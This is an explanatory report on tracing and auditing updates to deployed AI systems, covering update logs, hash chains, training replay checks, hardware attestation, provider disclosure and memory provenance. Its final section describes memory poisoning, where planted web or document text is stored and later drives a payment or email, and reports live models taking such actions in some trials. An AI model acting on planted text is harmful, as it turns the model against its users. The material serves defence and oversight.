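Suppose a British customer complains that on 10 March the assistant kept pushing store credit when they had asked for a refund. If the conversation took place at 3 p.m., the prompt edit cannot be the cause, because it was not yet live. Staff would have to look at the weights, and the new version from that morning would be only one possibility. If the conversation took place at 5 p.m., the edited line is the most likely cause. Staff could check by giving version 7.4 the same request several times with each prompt, because the record contains the exact wording of both.

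The record also shows that L. Chen signed both the edit and the waiver that exempted it from testing. That may be proper in a small organization, but an auditor would want to ask about it.

Record 1 is less informative. It identifies the ratings and the rule, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to favor store credit from those 18,240 conversations. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their own design has this limit, since a trail shows the order of events without showing that one caused another. Qiu is similarly careful, writing that incident reports should name the document, tool output, memory entry, policy change or model update that "preceded" the harmful decision.

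The Brown design would split record 1 into at least five entries, for the dataset, the training run, the evaluation, the approval and the deployment, linked by shared identifiers. In the paper's examples, each approval covers a particular dataset, version or rollout, but A. Mensah adopted rule 4 in January and version 7.4 did not exist until March. The approval would therefore have to cover a class of updates, such as all daily updates that pass the rule, and each release would have to refer to that approval.

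### How much should one record cover?

A company could write a record for each training example, batch, training step, checkpoint or release. Records of smaller units preserve more detail, but they are harder for a person to approve or even read.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, chose a very small unit. Their system writes a record at every training step:

$$R_t = \{\mathrm{ID}_t,\ \mu_t,\ h_{\Delta\theta_t},\ h_{t-1},\ \mathrm{timestamp}_t\}$$

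Here $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change that step *t* made to the weights, and $h_{\Delta\theta_t}$ is a hash of it, a short code that would differ if the change did. The metadata $\mu_t$ includes the type of update and the reason for it, and can include a hash of the batch of data. The next term, $h_{t-1}$, links the record to the previous one. The identifier can include a code for the customer whose data the step used, so that a company serving many customers could trace a poisoned batch to the account that sent it.

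The record has no field for an approver, and it is hard to see what one would contain, because a single training step has no purpose of its own and a run may have thousands of them. The hash lets an auditor with access to the saved weights confirm that a step changed them as recorded, but it doesn't show how the change affected the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues tested the system on a small model that learned to predict film ratings. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds per step, so speed is unlikely to be the main objection.

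Lists of individual examples can be useful even when nobody approves each example. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small language model to predict what short programs print, using programs that the model had written itself. For each new version, the training software sent a separate examining program a list of the programs it had used for training and internal testing. The examining program compared these lists with its own exam of 889 programs, found one match and left that question out. A record that described the data only as "2,100 self-written programs" would not have shown the overlap. Such lists also help when a user asks a company to delete their data, because the company has to know which batches contained it.

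A single record for a whole batch, as in invented record 1, doesn't identify individual users. If one customer had supplied 4,000 of the 18,240 ratings, nobody could tell from the record. The company would still know the day and the reward rule, which may be enough to find a faulty rule but not a malicious customer.

Most checkpoints never reach a user. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) separates choosing the best checkpoint within a training run from deciding whether a candidate should replace the current version. Only the second decision changes a deployed system, and the record of it has to identify the exact checkpoint. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which covers a speech-recognition project for three Kenyan languages, describes a standard procedure of releasing the checkpoint with the lowest error rate on validation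 data. For version 7 of the Dholuo model, however, the team tested and deployed the last checkpoint of the run and stored the slightly better one separately. Anyone who assumed the team had followed the standard procedure would have examined the wrong weights.

A record for a whole release is the easiest to approve, but it can combine changes that should be separate, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A release also includes more than the model's weights. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, keeps each old model with the data definitions and calibration it used, because the model file alone would not reproduce the earlier service.

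The best approach is probably to keep records of more than one size and link them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trained the DeepSeek-V4 models, keeps a record for each of five stages: continued pre-training, fine-tuning, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. One copy goes into a central registry and another stays beside the files it describes, so the history is still available if the registry is not. A company could approve releases, since those change the behaviour users see, and link each release record to the batches behind it. It could also list individual examples where it expects deletion requests or deliberate poisoning.

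This works for weights and prompts, but a memory entry can take effect as soon as the assistant saves it, with no release for anyone to approve.

### Who or what lets an update through

In several recent designs, training produces a candidate version, which must pass a release gate before it replaces the current one.

In *Phorecaster365*, a person decides whether a candidate model is released. A reviewer compares the candidate with the current model, looks for losses in important parts of the market, and checks that the candidate works with the surrounding software. The release record includes the approving authority and any conditions.

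Ghifiardi and Rachman put automatic tests before the human decision. A candidate that leaks a planted secret, for example, fails whatever its other scores. A review board then decides on the candidates that pass. Four roles have separate identities and storage permissions: one proposes changes (and may be an AI), one runs the jobs, one controls the test data and one decides on release. The person who decides cannot be the only reviewer of their own research. An approver's name means more under these rules, because the log can show that somebody else ran the tests. But Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run the loop, so nobody knows whether the board would reject anything.

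Human review of every candidate may be excessive for minor systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature, describes a scheme that requires human approval and fairness tests for higher-risk models and a lighter process for lower-risk ones. Under such a scheme, the record would also need the risk level and the name of whoever assigned it, because a low rating can let a candidate avoid human review.

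Other designs leave the decision to software, and their rules differ in strictness. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a model that keeps learning and growing while in use. A new version goes live only if it scores higher than the current one on recent data it has not trained on. *Regimes* (2026), a loop that finds and corrects an AI agent's failures, requires only that a change not lower the score. *OmniPilot* (2026), which predicts how fast language models will run on different processors, lets the prediction error rise by up to 0.5 percentage points.

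That tolerance mattered in the one update that *OmniPilot* reports, where the new version passed even though the error rose from 5.89 to 6.19 percent. Some tolerance is sensible because the measurements are slightly noisy. But each candidate is compared only with the version just before it, so ten updates in a row could add 5 points of error, and all ten records would correctly show a pass. A log should therefore also include a comparison with a fixed earlier version.

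*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) offers a fuller record of an automatic decision, with the permitted loss, the confidence level, the final estimates, the verdict, the number of human-labelled examples used and a breakdown by subgroup. An outsider can recompute the verdict from the logged data. The method also limits the risk of wrong verdicts across a whole series of updates with a single statistical guarantee, but small permitted losses could still add up.

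Schröder's experiments show why the record needs more than a bare "pass". The gate inside the training loop accepted any candidate with a net gain on its tests, however small, and in the final series it accepted all twelve. Three of those gains fell short of the software's own significance threshold and could have been chance. All three candidates still beat their predecessors on the separate exam, one of them by 99 wins to 55 losses. But in an earlier series, the gate accepted a candidate that got 91 exam questions right, compared with its predecessor's 101. Schröder could report all this because the software had recorded the significance of each result, even though the gate did not use it.

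A second gate, for releases, skipped one of its checks if the set of reserved tasks for that check was empty, and for a time one kind of release had no such tasks. An entry reading "passed all checks" would then have been true but misleading. However, the record of each release includes the parent version, the datasets, the training settings and the full gate report, so a careful reader could notice a missing check.

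The log should also include rejected candidates. *Regimes* records them with the stage at which they failed. If a company tries twenty candidates and releases the only one that passes, the pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because one in twenty may pass by luck. A record of only HH, the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, would not show how many other candidates it was chosen over.

It is unknown how many companies use gates like these. Jiang and colleagues examined public documents on more than 20 industrial models and found that companies rarely disclose how they decide to release an update. The researchers recommend that companies publish a note with each release listing changes in the data and training objectives, changes that affect safety, and any abilities that got worse.

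## How could an outsider tell that the record is true and complete?

A company writes its update log on its own computers, and after an accident it may have a motive to change it. Cryptographic methods can show with little effort that nobody has altered an entry since the company wrote it. A regulator, a court's expert or a customer will find it much harder to establish that the entry was accurate, that no update is missing, and that the model in the log is the one answering requests.

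### Detecting a changed entry

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a one-line prompt or all the weights of a model. The same input always gives the same code, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 code, so if a file's code matches its earlier one, that is very good evidence that the file is unchanged.

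In the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues designed, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the pieces end to end. The result is a hash chain. The table continues the invented furniture shop's log with a third entry, in which the shop restores its old refund policy. The codes are made up and shortened to four characters.

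| Entry | Content | Previous code held in the entry | Original code | Code after someone alters 0413 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | Weights, version 7.3 to 7.4 | a90c | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| 0413 | System prompt, version 31 to 32; no tests | 8c1f | e27a | 93b4 |
| 0414 | System prompt, version 32 to 33 | e27a | 51d0 | Chain broken: 0414 holds e27a, not 93b4 |

Suppose a customer complains, and someone at the shop changes "no tests" in entry 0413 to "tests passed". The code for 0413 becomes 93b4, but entry 0414 still contains the old code, e27a. An auditor who recomputes the codes will find the mismatch. The log is tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect a change even though nothing prevented it.

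The forger can repair the break by writing 93b4 into entry 0414, but this changes that entry's own code, so the forger also has to correct every later entry. A computer can do that for a million entries in seconds. A hash chain will therefore expose an employee who can edit only one entry, but not a company that rebuilds its whole log. It also shows no break if someone deletes the newest entries.

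The company can fix this by depositing the latest code with someone it does not control. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an outside timestamping or transparency service, and a regulator could do the same job. The code is 32 bytes long and reveals none of the log's text. If the shop deposits a code every midnight, a log that it rebuilds in April will not match the code from 11 March. But changes it makes to the day's entries before midnight will go undetected. Everyone outside must also receive the same code, or the company could keep one log for the regulator and another for its customers.

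Digital signatures connect an entry to a person. L. Chen, who approved the prompt edit, has a private key that only Chen can use. Software combines the key with the entry to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A colleague without the private key cannot forge Chen's approval, and Chen cannot easily deny it later. The signature is much weaker evidence that Chen approved the edit if the IT department holds everybody's keys, or if the release software signs automatically in Chen's name.

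A simple chain is awkward when an outsider should see only one entry, because the outsider needs all the later entries to get from that one to the deposited code. A Merkle tree solves this. The company hashes each entry, then hashes the codes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until a single code remains, called the root. With four entries, the calculation is

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

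The company deposits the root. A customer who has entry 3 needs only $h_4$ and $h_{12}$ to recompute the root and compare it with the deposited one. Those two codes make up an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one code to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 codes (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The shop could prove to a customer that the refund edit was in its log without showing its other updates.

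Short, predictable entries need an extra precaution, because an outsider could guess the text and test the guess against the entry's hash. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking outsourced training, adds 256 random bits to each record before hashing it.

### An intact log can still be wrong

A hash protects a false entry as well as a true one. When Ollama switched weight files during Ghifiardi and Rachman's test, their software recorded the old version for the whole run, and a hash chain would have preserved that mistake. A chain also cannot reveal an update that nobody entered. The prompt history that xAI published in 2025 lacked the line about not being afraid to offend, and if that history had been hashed, every hash would have been correct. A company could also log version 7.4 honestly while sending some requests to a cheaper model.

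An auditor can catch some omissions by comparing entries. If each record of a weight update includes a hash of the checkpoint before and after, the "after" hash in one record should match the "before" hash in the next. An unrecorded round of training between the two updates would make them differ. But the auditor has to know that the hashes came from the real files, and the comparison would not reveal a second model that the company trained and served separately.

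If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the log. For models with secret weights, such as GPT-5 and Claude, an outsider would have only a hash and the company's claim about which weights produced it. Many companies also store weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the hash even if the answers hardly change, so a log needs a hash of each form that the company serves.

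### Repeating the training

An auditor who has the starting checkpoint, the data and the settings can check a training record by running the training again. The rerun usually produces slightly different weights even when everyone is honest, because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. The processors that train AI models add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently.

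An auditor who accepts weights that are only nearly the same could miss something important, because a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, may need only a few training examples. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed the order of every sum, using a software library owned by their employer, Gensyn. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 processors over 29.5 days, then published the data, a hash for every training step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits.

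Repeating the whole run on one such computer is impractical, so Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. The slower software also limited how much training the company could do. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much data as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model that scores higher on benchmarks.

Checking a random sample of steps takes less work. In ReplayAudit, the company doing the training hashes the record of each step and saves a complete checkpoint every few steps. It then hands over a code that commits it to the whole record. The auditor chooses steps at random only after that, because a company that knew the choice in advance could do only those steps honestly. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the checkpoint before it and repeats the training from there.

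When *k* of the *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* of them, the chance of picking at least one false step is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

When an outsider checks ten randomly chosen steps from a run of 200, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5 percent if one step is false and 41 percent if ten are. Small, isolated changes are hard to find this way.

Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and a skipped update in a 100-step training run on a model with 7 billion weights. The random check caught one of the false reports at step 35, where the size of the change was recorded as zero but was about 0.085 in the repeat. The audit stopped there, after 145 seconds. The training took 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

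They also tried concentrating on steps with unusual figures. In tests with known cheats, this cut the time for a full audit by 49 and 67 percent when the company had quadrupled the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights). But it made the audit 38 percent longer when the company had skipped updates, because the skipped steps did not look unusual.

Repeating parts of a training run is a more reliable check than looking for unusual figures in its record. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested several statistical detectors on fabricated training runs that reused genuine statistics, and none could tell them from honest runs. Repeating random segments did catch them. If a fraction *f* of the run is fabricated and the verifier repeats *m* segments, the chance of catching it is at least $1-(1-f)^m$. Five segments would expose a run that is one-third fake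 about 87 percent of the time. The models in these experiments had at most 500,000 weights, so the computing required may be quite different for a language model.

*Verde* (2025) describes a procedure for settling a dispute between two companies that run the same training and get different weights, without repeating the whole run. The procedure narrows the dispute to a single training step, then to a single operation within that step, which a referee can repeat with little computation. It at least doubles the total computation, because two companies have to do the training.

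A company may refuse to let an auditor see its weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a check in which the company repeats the chosen part of the training inside a protected area of its own processor, and the client receives only the verdict. By their calculations, if a company skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 percent of the work would reveal it 87 percent of the time. A change to a tenth of the weights at a single step would be much harder to detect. Even checking half the work would find it only 50 to 75 percent of the time, depending on how finely the company divides its records.

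These tests used fixed datasets. To repeat one of Composer's five-hourly updates, an auditor would also need the users' conversations and the reward signals that Cursor computed from them. The check could also pass when the model had learned something harmful. Cursor's training ran as its engineers had set it up, so repeating it would have reproduced the broken tool calls without showing anything wrong with the record. Xia and colleagues likewise exclude harmful data that the client and company agreed to use.

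### Proving a result without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove the result of a calculation while keeping the inputs secret. Software translates the calculation into equations and produces a proof. Producing the proof is slow, but outsiders can check it very quickly.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to the link between a model and its training data. The company commits to a dataset in advance, then proves that each training step followed the declared procedure. To keep the proofs manageable, the method trains only a small set of added weights. Even so, at the reported 17 to 31 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two to four days.

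Proving a full training run for a large language model remains impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. *zkLLMPoT* instead proves only the score of a finished checkpoint. The company commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the company proves how the committed weights scored on them. A regulator could use this to check a safety score in an update record with questions the company had not seen. The proof would not show how the model got those weights or whether the company was serving them to customers.

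### Linking the log to the served model

Some processors can produce a signed report, called an attestation, of the software they are running. The processor keeps a program in memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the software and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A customer can compare the attestation with the log before sending any data.

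Attestation no longer slows down a served model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent on well-configured systems, though some common configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. They work at Confidential.ai, but academic researchers Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses nearly as low, 4 to 8 percent, on an older generation of Nvidia chips.

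Security is a bigger concern than speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works and measured only how much it slows the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that the design of such hardware does not protect it against someone with physical access. This weakness matters here because the company under scrutiny may own the building where the machines are kept.

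The attestation describes the software at launch, so a model that keeps learning would behave differently under the same attestation after it adjusted its weights or read a new memory entry. To cover these changes, the attested program would have to log each update itself and refuse to load any weights or prompt without a matching entry. That would also make it much harder to leave an update out of the log. Asad and Grunseid did not test such a program, and its overhead in a system that updates every few hours could be higher than that of attestation alone.

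An outsider could also recompute individual answers. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considered agreements between rival countries to restrain AI development, where neither side would trust the other's reports. A verifier who has the weights and knows the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together can reproduce the model's output to the last bit. The rounding errors can therefore be used to identify the whole setup. The method failed only for a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

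The server can run at full speed, and the only changing detail it needs to record is the number of requests in each batch. Earlier methods forced the additions into a fixed order. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this reduced a server's throughput by about 61 percent at first and by about 34 percent after further engineering.

An outsider without any of this information can only send questions and study the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for a swapped model using the text alone, but the tester needs the weights of the model the provider claims to serve, which rules out most closed models. It is also hard to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only a few requests. Honest providers choose their own system prompts and randomness settings, usually without documenting them, and *CertClaim* (2026) notes that existing tests can mistake a change in these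 for a different model. The furniture shop's edited refund policy might cause such a false alarm. A tester who could see the update log could allow for the edit.

The published costs come from very different systems, so they are only a rough guide to what a company would pay.

| Check | Size of model tested | Reported cost | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of any training step (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion weights | About 5 times as much computing as ordinary training | Public weights, data and code |
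| Repetition of random steps (Xia and colleagues) | 1.5 to 14 billion | Under 1% for recording; 13–77% more time per step to make training repeatable | Weights, data and matching hardware |
| Repetition in a protected area (Jin and colleagues) | 8 to 14 billion, among language models | Training 11–36% slower; 131–304 GB stored per 2,048 examples | Trust in the protected hardware |
| Statistics and repeated segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | Up to 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | Saved segments and a training run of its own |
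| Proof of fine-tuning (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Small set of added weights | 17–31 seconds per step to prove; milliseconds to check | The proof and the company's commitment to its data |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41–131 seconds for the main operations; under half a second to check | The proof and its own test questions |
| Attested hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | Up to 397 billion | 1–3% for serving; 10–13% for training on eight chips | Trust in the manufacturer and the site |
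| Recomputed answers (Cankaya) | Several open models | One extra number per batch, plus the checker's computing | Weights and full details of the setup |

A company that updates its model every day can afford to hash every checkpoint, and it can probably afford attested serving for every update too. Multiplying training costs by five would be hard to justify for routine updates. A regulator could instead ask for repeatable training and check a few updates at random, accepting that it would miss some small changes.

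### What companies disclose now

*Silent Updates* (2026) examines how much of this outsiders can check today. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially changes what users experience and the provider does not disclose it publicly. Their scorecard has 29 questions about matters such as version names, changelogs and safety reports, worth up to 37 points. The nine providers they scored averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4 percent, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They also rated seven hosts, companies that serve models on their own infrastructure, on a separate four-point scale. Six scored three points and Fireworks AI scored two.

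All nine providers include a date or version in their model names, eight keep a public changelog, and seven publish safety results with numbers. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while programmers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not match its names to the dated versions.

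Anthropic came closest, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 identifies a fixed version that programmers can request. But some of the report's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions.

Outsiders may also miss changes to a model if its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The changelog recorded those changes, but most changelogs cover launches and prices better than changes to existing models. Abraham and Bucknall count three or four providers that document changes in behaviour (the paper gives both numbers) and two that point out changes affecting safety.

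The hosting service Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash and request the same version months later. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies, but the practice shows that a commercial service can give every version a permanent identifier. A provider that keeps its weights secret could publish hashes too, since a hash does not reveal the weights.

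One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so it is unclear how closely two raters would have agreed. The scorecard also measures only what outsiders can see, so a company with an excellent private log would score no higher than one with no log.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports a similar review of 13 companies, none of which published enough to link a safety evaluation to the served system. In its tests, model behaviour could vary with the host, the language of the request and the date. No one could trace these differences to a particular cause from the public documents.

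### Deciding which updates to announce

Publishing the whole log might not help the people who use the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which even an expert cannot work out why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded the necessary information. In other cases a record exists, but it is too technical to be useful, or the user cannot get at it in time. For example, a doctor treating an emergency patient will not stop to read release notes. Thirty updates a week would make this worse, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes to report and to whom.

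Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty for the provider:

- A capability trigger applies when benchmark scores shift beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or the model gains a dangerous ability. The provider must carry out a full new evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies when the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The provider must update its documentation.
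- A component trigger applies when the provider changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the available tools or the rules for routing requests. The provider must log the change and disclose it within a fixed period.

The furniture shop's refund edit would set off the component trigger regardless of its effect on customers. The new weights from the same morning would count only if the tests showed a large enough change. As with release gates, small changes could add up unless the provider also compares each version with the last one it disclosed. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open how to set them.

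Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers may optimise for the reference tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. A model that learns from its users also learns from its testers, so it could drift this way without anyone intending to cheat. Changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use prompts the provider has never seen would help, but Abraham and Bucknall do not expect either measure to solve the problem completely.

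Outside testing also requires permission. Six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking. One of them is Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want regulators to protect people who test models in good faith for research or oversight, if they meet conditions such as publishing their methods and notifying the provider.

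## Can an entry in an assistant's memory be traced to where it came from?

A memory entry takes effect without a release, so there may be no approval to look up if the entry causes harm. An investigator will want to know which conversation, document or tool it came from.

### How an assistant writes an entry

Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant, works in two steps, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026). A language model first picks out facts worth keeping from each pair of messages. Another model call then compares each fact with similar stored entries and adds the fact, updates an old entry or deletes one. When the user returns with a question, the software searches the store and puts the relevant entries into the context window along with the question. Other assistants also write entries from documents, tool output or their own notes on a failed task.

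Memory entries are much easier to investigate than a change to the weights. Each one is a separate piece of text that a person can read, and deleting it doesn't change the model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, notes that ChatGPT users can view, correct and delete saved memories, and that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit its memory files directly. An investigator who suspects an entry can remove it, ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers change.

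Testing whether an entry affects the assistant's answers doesn't show where the entry came from. Condensing a conversation into an entry discards most of it, and the reference to the source can easily be lost too.

### Three conversations, one summary

Suppose a customer of the invented furniture shop who wants a sofa talks to the shop's assistant on three days. The assistant stores a fact from each conversation, merges the three facts into a summary, and uses the summary to plan a delivery.

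| Entry | Text | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hallway is 80 cm wide | Conversation, 3 March |
| 2 | Fourth floor, no lift | Conversation, 9 March |
| 3 | Wants the Larch sofa, 76 cm at its narrowest | Conversation, 14 March |
| 4 | The Larch will fit through the hallway. Two people must carry it up. | Entries 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Offer delivery of the Larch on 20 March with a crew of two | Entry 4 |

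On 16 March the customer measures again and finds that the hallway is only 70 cm wide.

If the assistant's memory contains only the text of the summary, nothing links the new hallway width to it. The sofa's measurements are missing, as is any record that the first sentence depended on a hallway measurement. The assistant may save "the hallway is 70 cm wide" next to "the Larch will fit through the hallway" and later retrieve either one. After a failed delivery, staff could see that the summary was wrong, but not whether the customer, the product database or the model had made the mistake.

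The last column of the table contains parent links, which connect each entry to whatever the assistant made it from. Software can use these links to start at entry 1, find entry 4 and then entry 5, and withdraw both. It can then rebuild the summary from the corrected width and the two facts that were already correct. The new summary will rule out the Larch but still specify two people on the stairs. Staff can also see that the wrong figure came from the customer on 3 March.

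Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested what happens when a model's memory keeps a conclusion but not the information behind it. In one problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, but the model has accepted a false statement that the pens cost $27 in total. It therefore calculates a total of $55 instead of $46. Kwon reduced the conversation to a short note, then told the model that the figure for the pens was wrong. When the note contained the total but not the prices, four of the eight models confidently repeated the wrong total. They declined to answer when the memory was empty, so they did worse with the note than without it.

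The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test declined in both situations. But when the software required them to fill in a figure, as many business tools do, they entered the wrong one in 72 to 100 percent of cases. Kwon's remedy is to store the prices and quantities but not the total, which the model can recalculate. A single instruction to do this let models recover the right answer in 49 to 88 percent of cases, and in all cases when a more capable model wrote the notes. This works only if the source is short, because a long conversation will not fit in a note. That is one reason to keep the original and link to it.

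Links can also disappear later through ordinary programming mistakes. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory product, altk-evolve, whose merging step rebuilt each entry's details from a fixed list of fields. The step silently dropped any provenance field not on the list, including the count of earlier lessons supporting the entry. The developers now automatically test that merging preserves these fields.

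WikiTrace, the system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), avoids merging. It draws lessons from one task at a time, links each lesson to an unchanged record of that task, and never edits or deletes a lesson. Every lesson therefore has one source, though the store keeps growing. Checking a lesson against its record can reveal a mistake. In an example from the paper, an agent had stored a rule that a household task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp, but the record behind the rule contradicted it. The agent followed the rule and failed a task that it could do without memory.

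### Which entries need correcting?

If the customer's hallway had turned out to be 78 cm wide, entry 1 would have been wrong but the summary would still have been right. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They simulated an assistant that received 24 facts, 6 of them wrong, and stored its own yes-or-no conclusions. They corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

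Even after the fact was corrected, the assistant got only 90.7 percent of later test questions right while the outdated conclusion remained in memory, compared with 99.6 percent once the researchers removed it. But only about a quarter of the entries derived from a corrected fact needed to change.

Chae and colleagues then asked a language model to record only the parents that had materially supported each conclusion. In chains of five conclusions, these links reached about half of the descendants, but in chains of every length they reached 95 to 100 percent of the entries that needed correcting. The same number of links chosen at random reached about two-thirds of those entries.

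Recording half the links can be enough because some parents are redundant. Suppose the shop can deliver if either the customer or a neighbour is at home, and both will be. The assistant concludes that the shop can deliver, and records only the customer being home as a parent of that conclusion. The conclusion still holds if the neighbour goes away. If the customer goes away, the assistant follows the link to the conclusion and checks it again.

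That check has to include the neighbour, whom the assistant never recorded as a parent. This was easy in the simulation because each conclusion followed a known rule with a fixed list of inputs, but real conversations have no such list. An investigator who wants to know every conversation that influenced an entry also needs the missing half, so links that are good enough for repairs may be too incomplete for an inquiry.

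A memory entry can link to the correct source and still be out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a newer record replaces the one behind a memory, but the memory and its link don't change. Someone who followed the link and saw only the old record would find that it matched the memory. The archive in that experiment therefore returns both records, so the assistant misses the correction only if it doesn't use one of its limited checks on that entry.

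### MemLineage

Outsiders may plant text in web pages or documents in the hope that an assistant will store it and act on it, so parent links are also useful for security. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system that uses them to decide what an assistant may do. It works in four steps:

1. When a user, tool or assistant writes an entry, the software records the writer, the time, a trust level and the parents. It also records hashes of the original data and of the text in the context window. It signs all of this with the writer's key.
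2. The software adds a hash for the entry to an append-only log, built as a Merkle tree. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason, while the original hash stays in the log, which may sit badly with a right to deletion.
3. The software links the new entry to the entries that were in the context window at the time. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new text.
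4. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an email, the software checks the trust level of the entries behind it.

Trust levels run from 0, for the user's own instructions, to 3, for outside content. A new entry *c* takes the worst level among its parents *p* whose weight *w* is above a threshold *τ*:

$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

If the shop's assistant summarises a web page about cleaning sofas, the summary gets level 3, even though the assistant wrote it. The assistant can still use the summary to answer a question about stains. But if it proposes a payment based on the summary, the software can refuse, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the assistant try again. The software can also replace a suspicious detail with a trusted one, such as the payee on a genuine bill.

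MemLineage records a writer for each entry but no approver. The approval decision comes when the assistant tries to act on the entry, which is more practical than asking a person to approve every sentence the assistant remembers. But this does not stop harmful entries, such as bad advice, that never lead to a sensitive action.

The main test used fixed scripts in place of the assistant and the attacker, so no language model was involved. It covered three ways of getting untrusted content into memory and then into an action. An unprotected assistant failed against all three. Signatures and a log without parent links stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. Signatures alone failed when the assistant had written the entry itself, because the signature was genuine and nothing in the entry identified the outside source.

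In another scripted test, the assistant summarised a supplier's document in one session. In the next, it retrieved only the summary and proposed sending an email. A system that checked only signatures treated the summary as trusted and let the email go out. MemLineage still had the link between the summary and the document, and blocked the email.

Ouyang and Hou also ran this test on live models. Without MemLineage, GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, with or without MemLineage. The samples are very small, and GPT-5.3-Codex's result with MemLineage is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16 percent.

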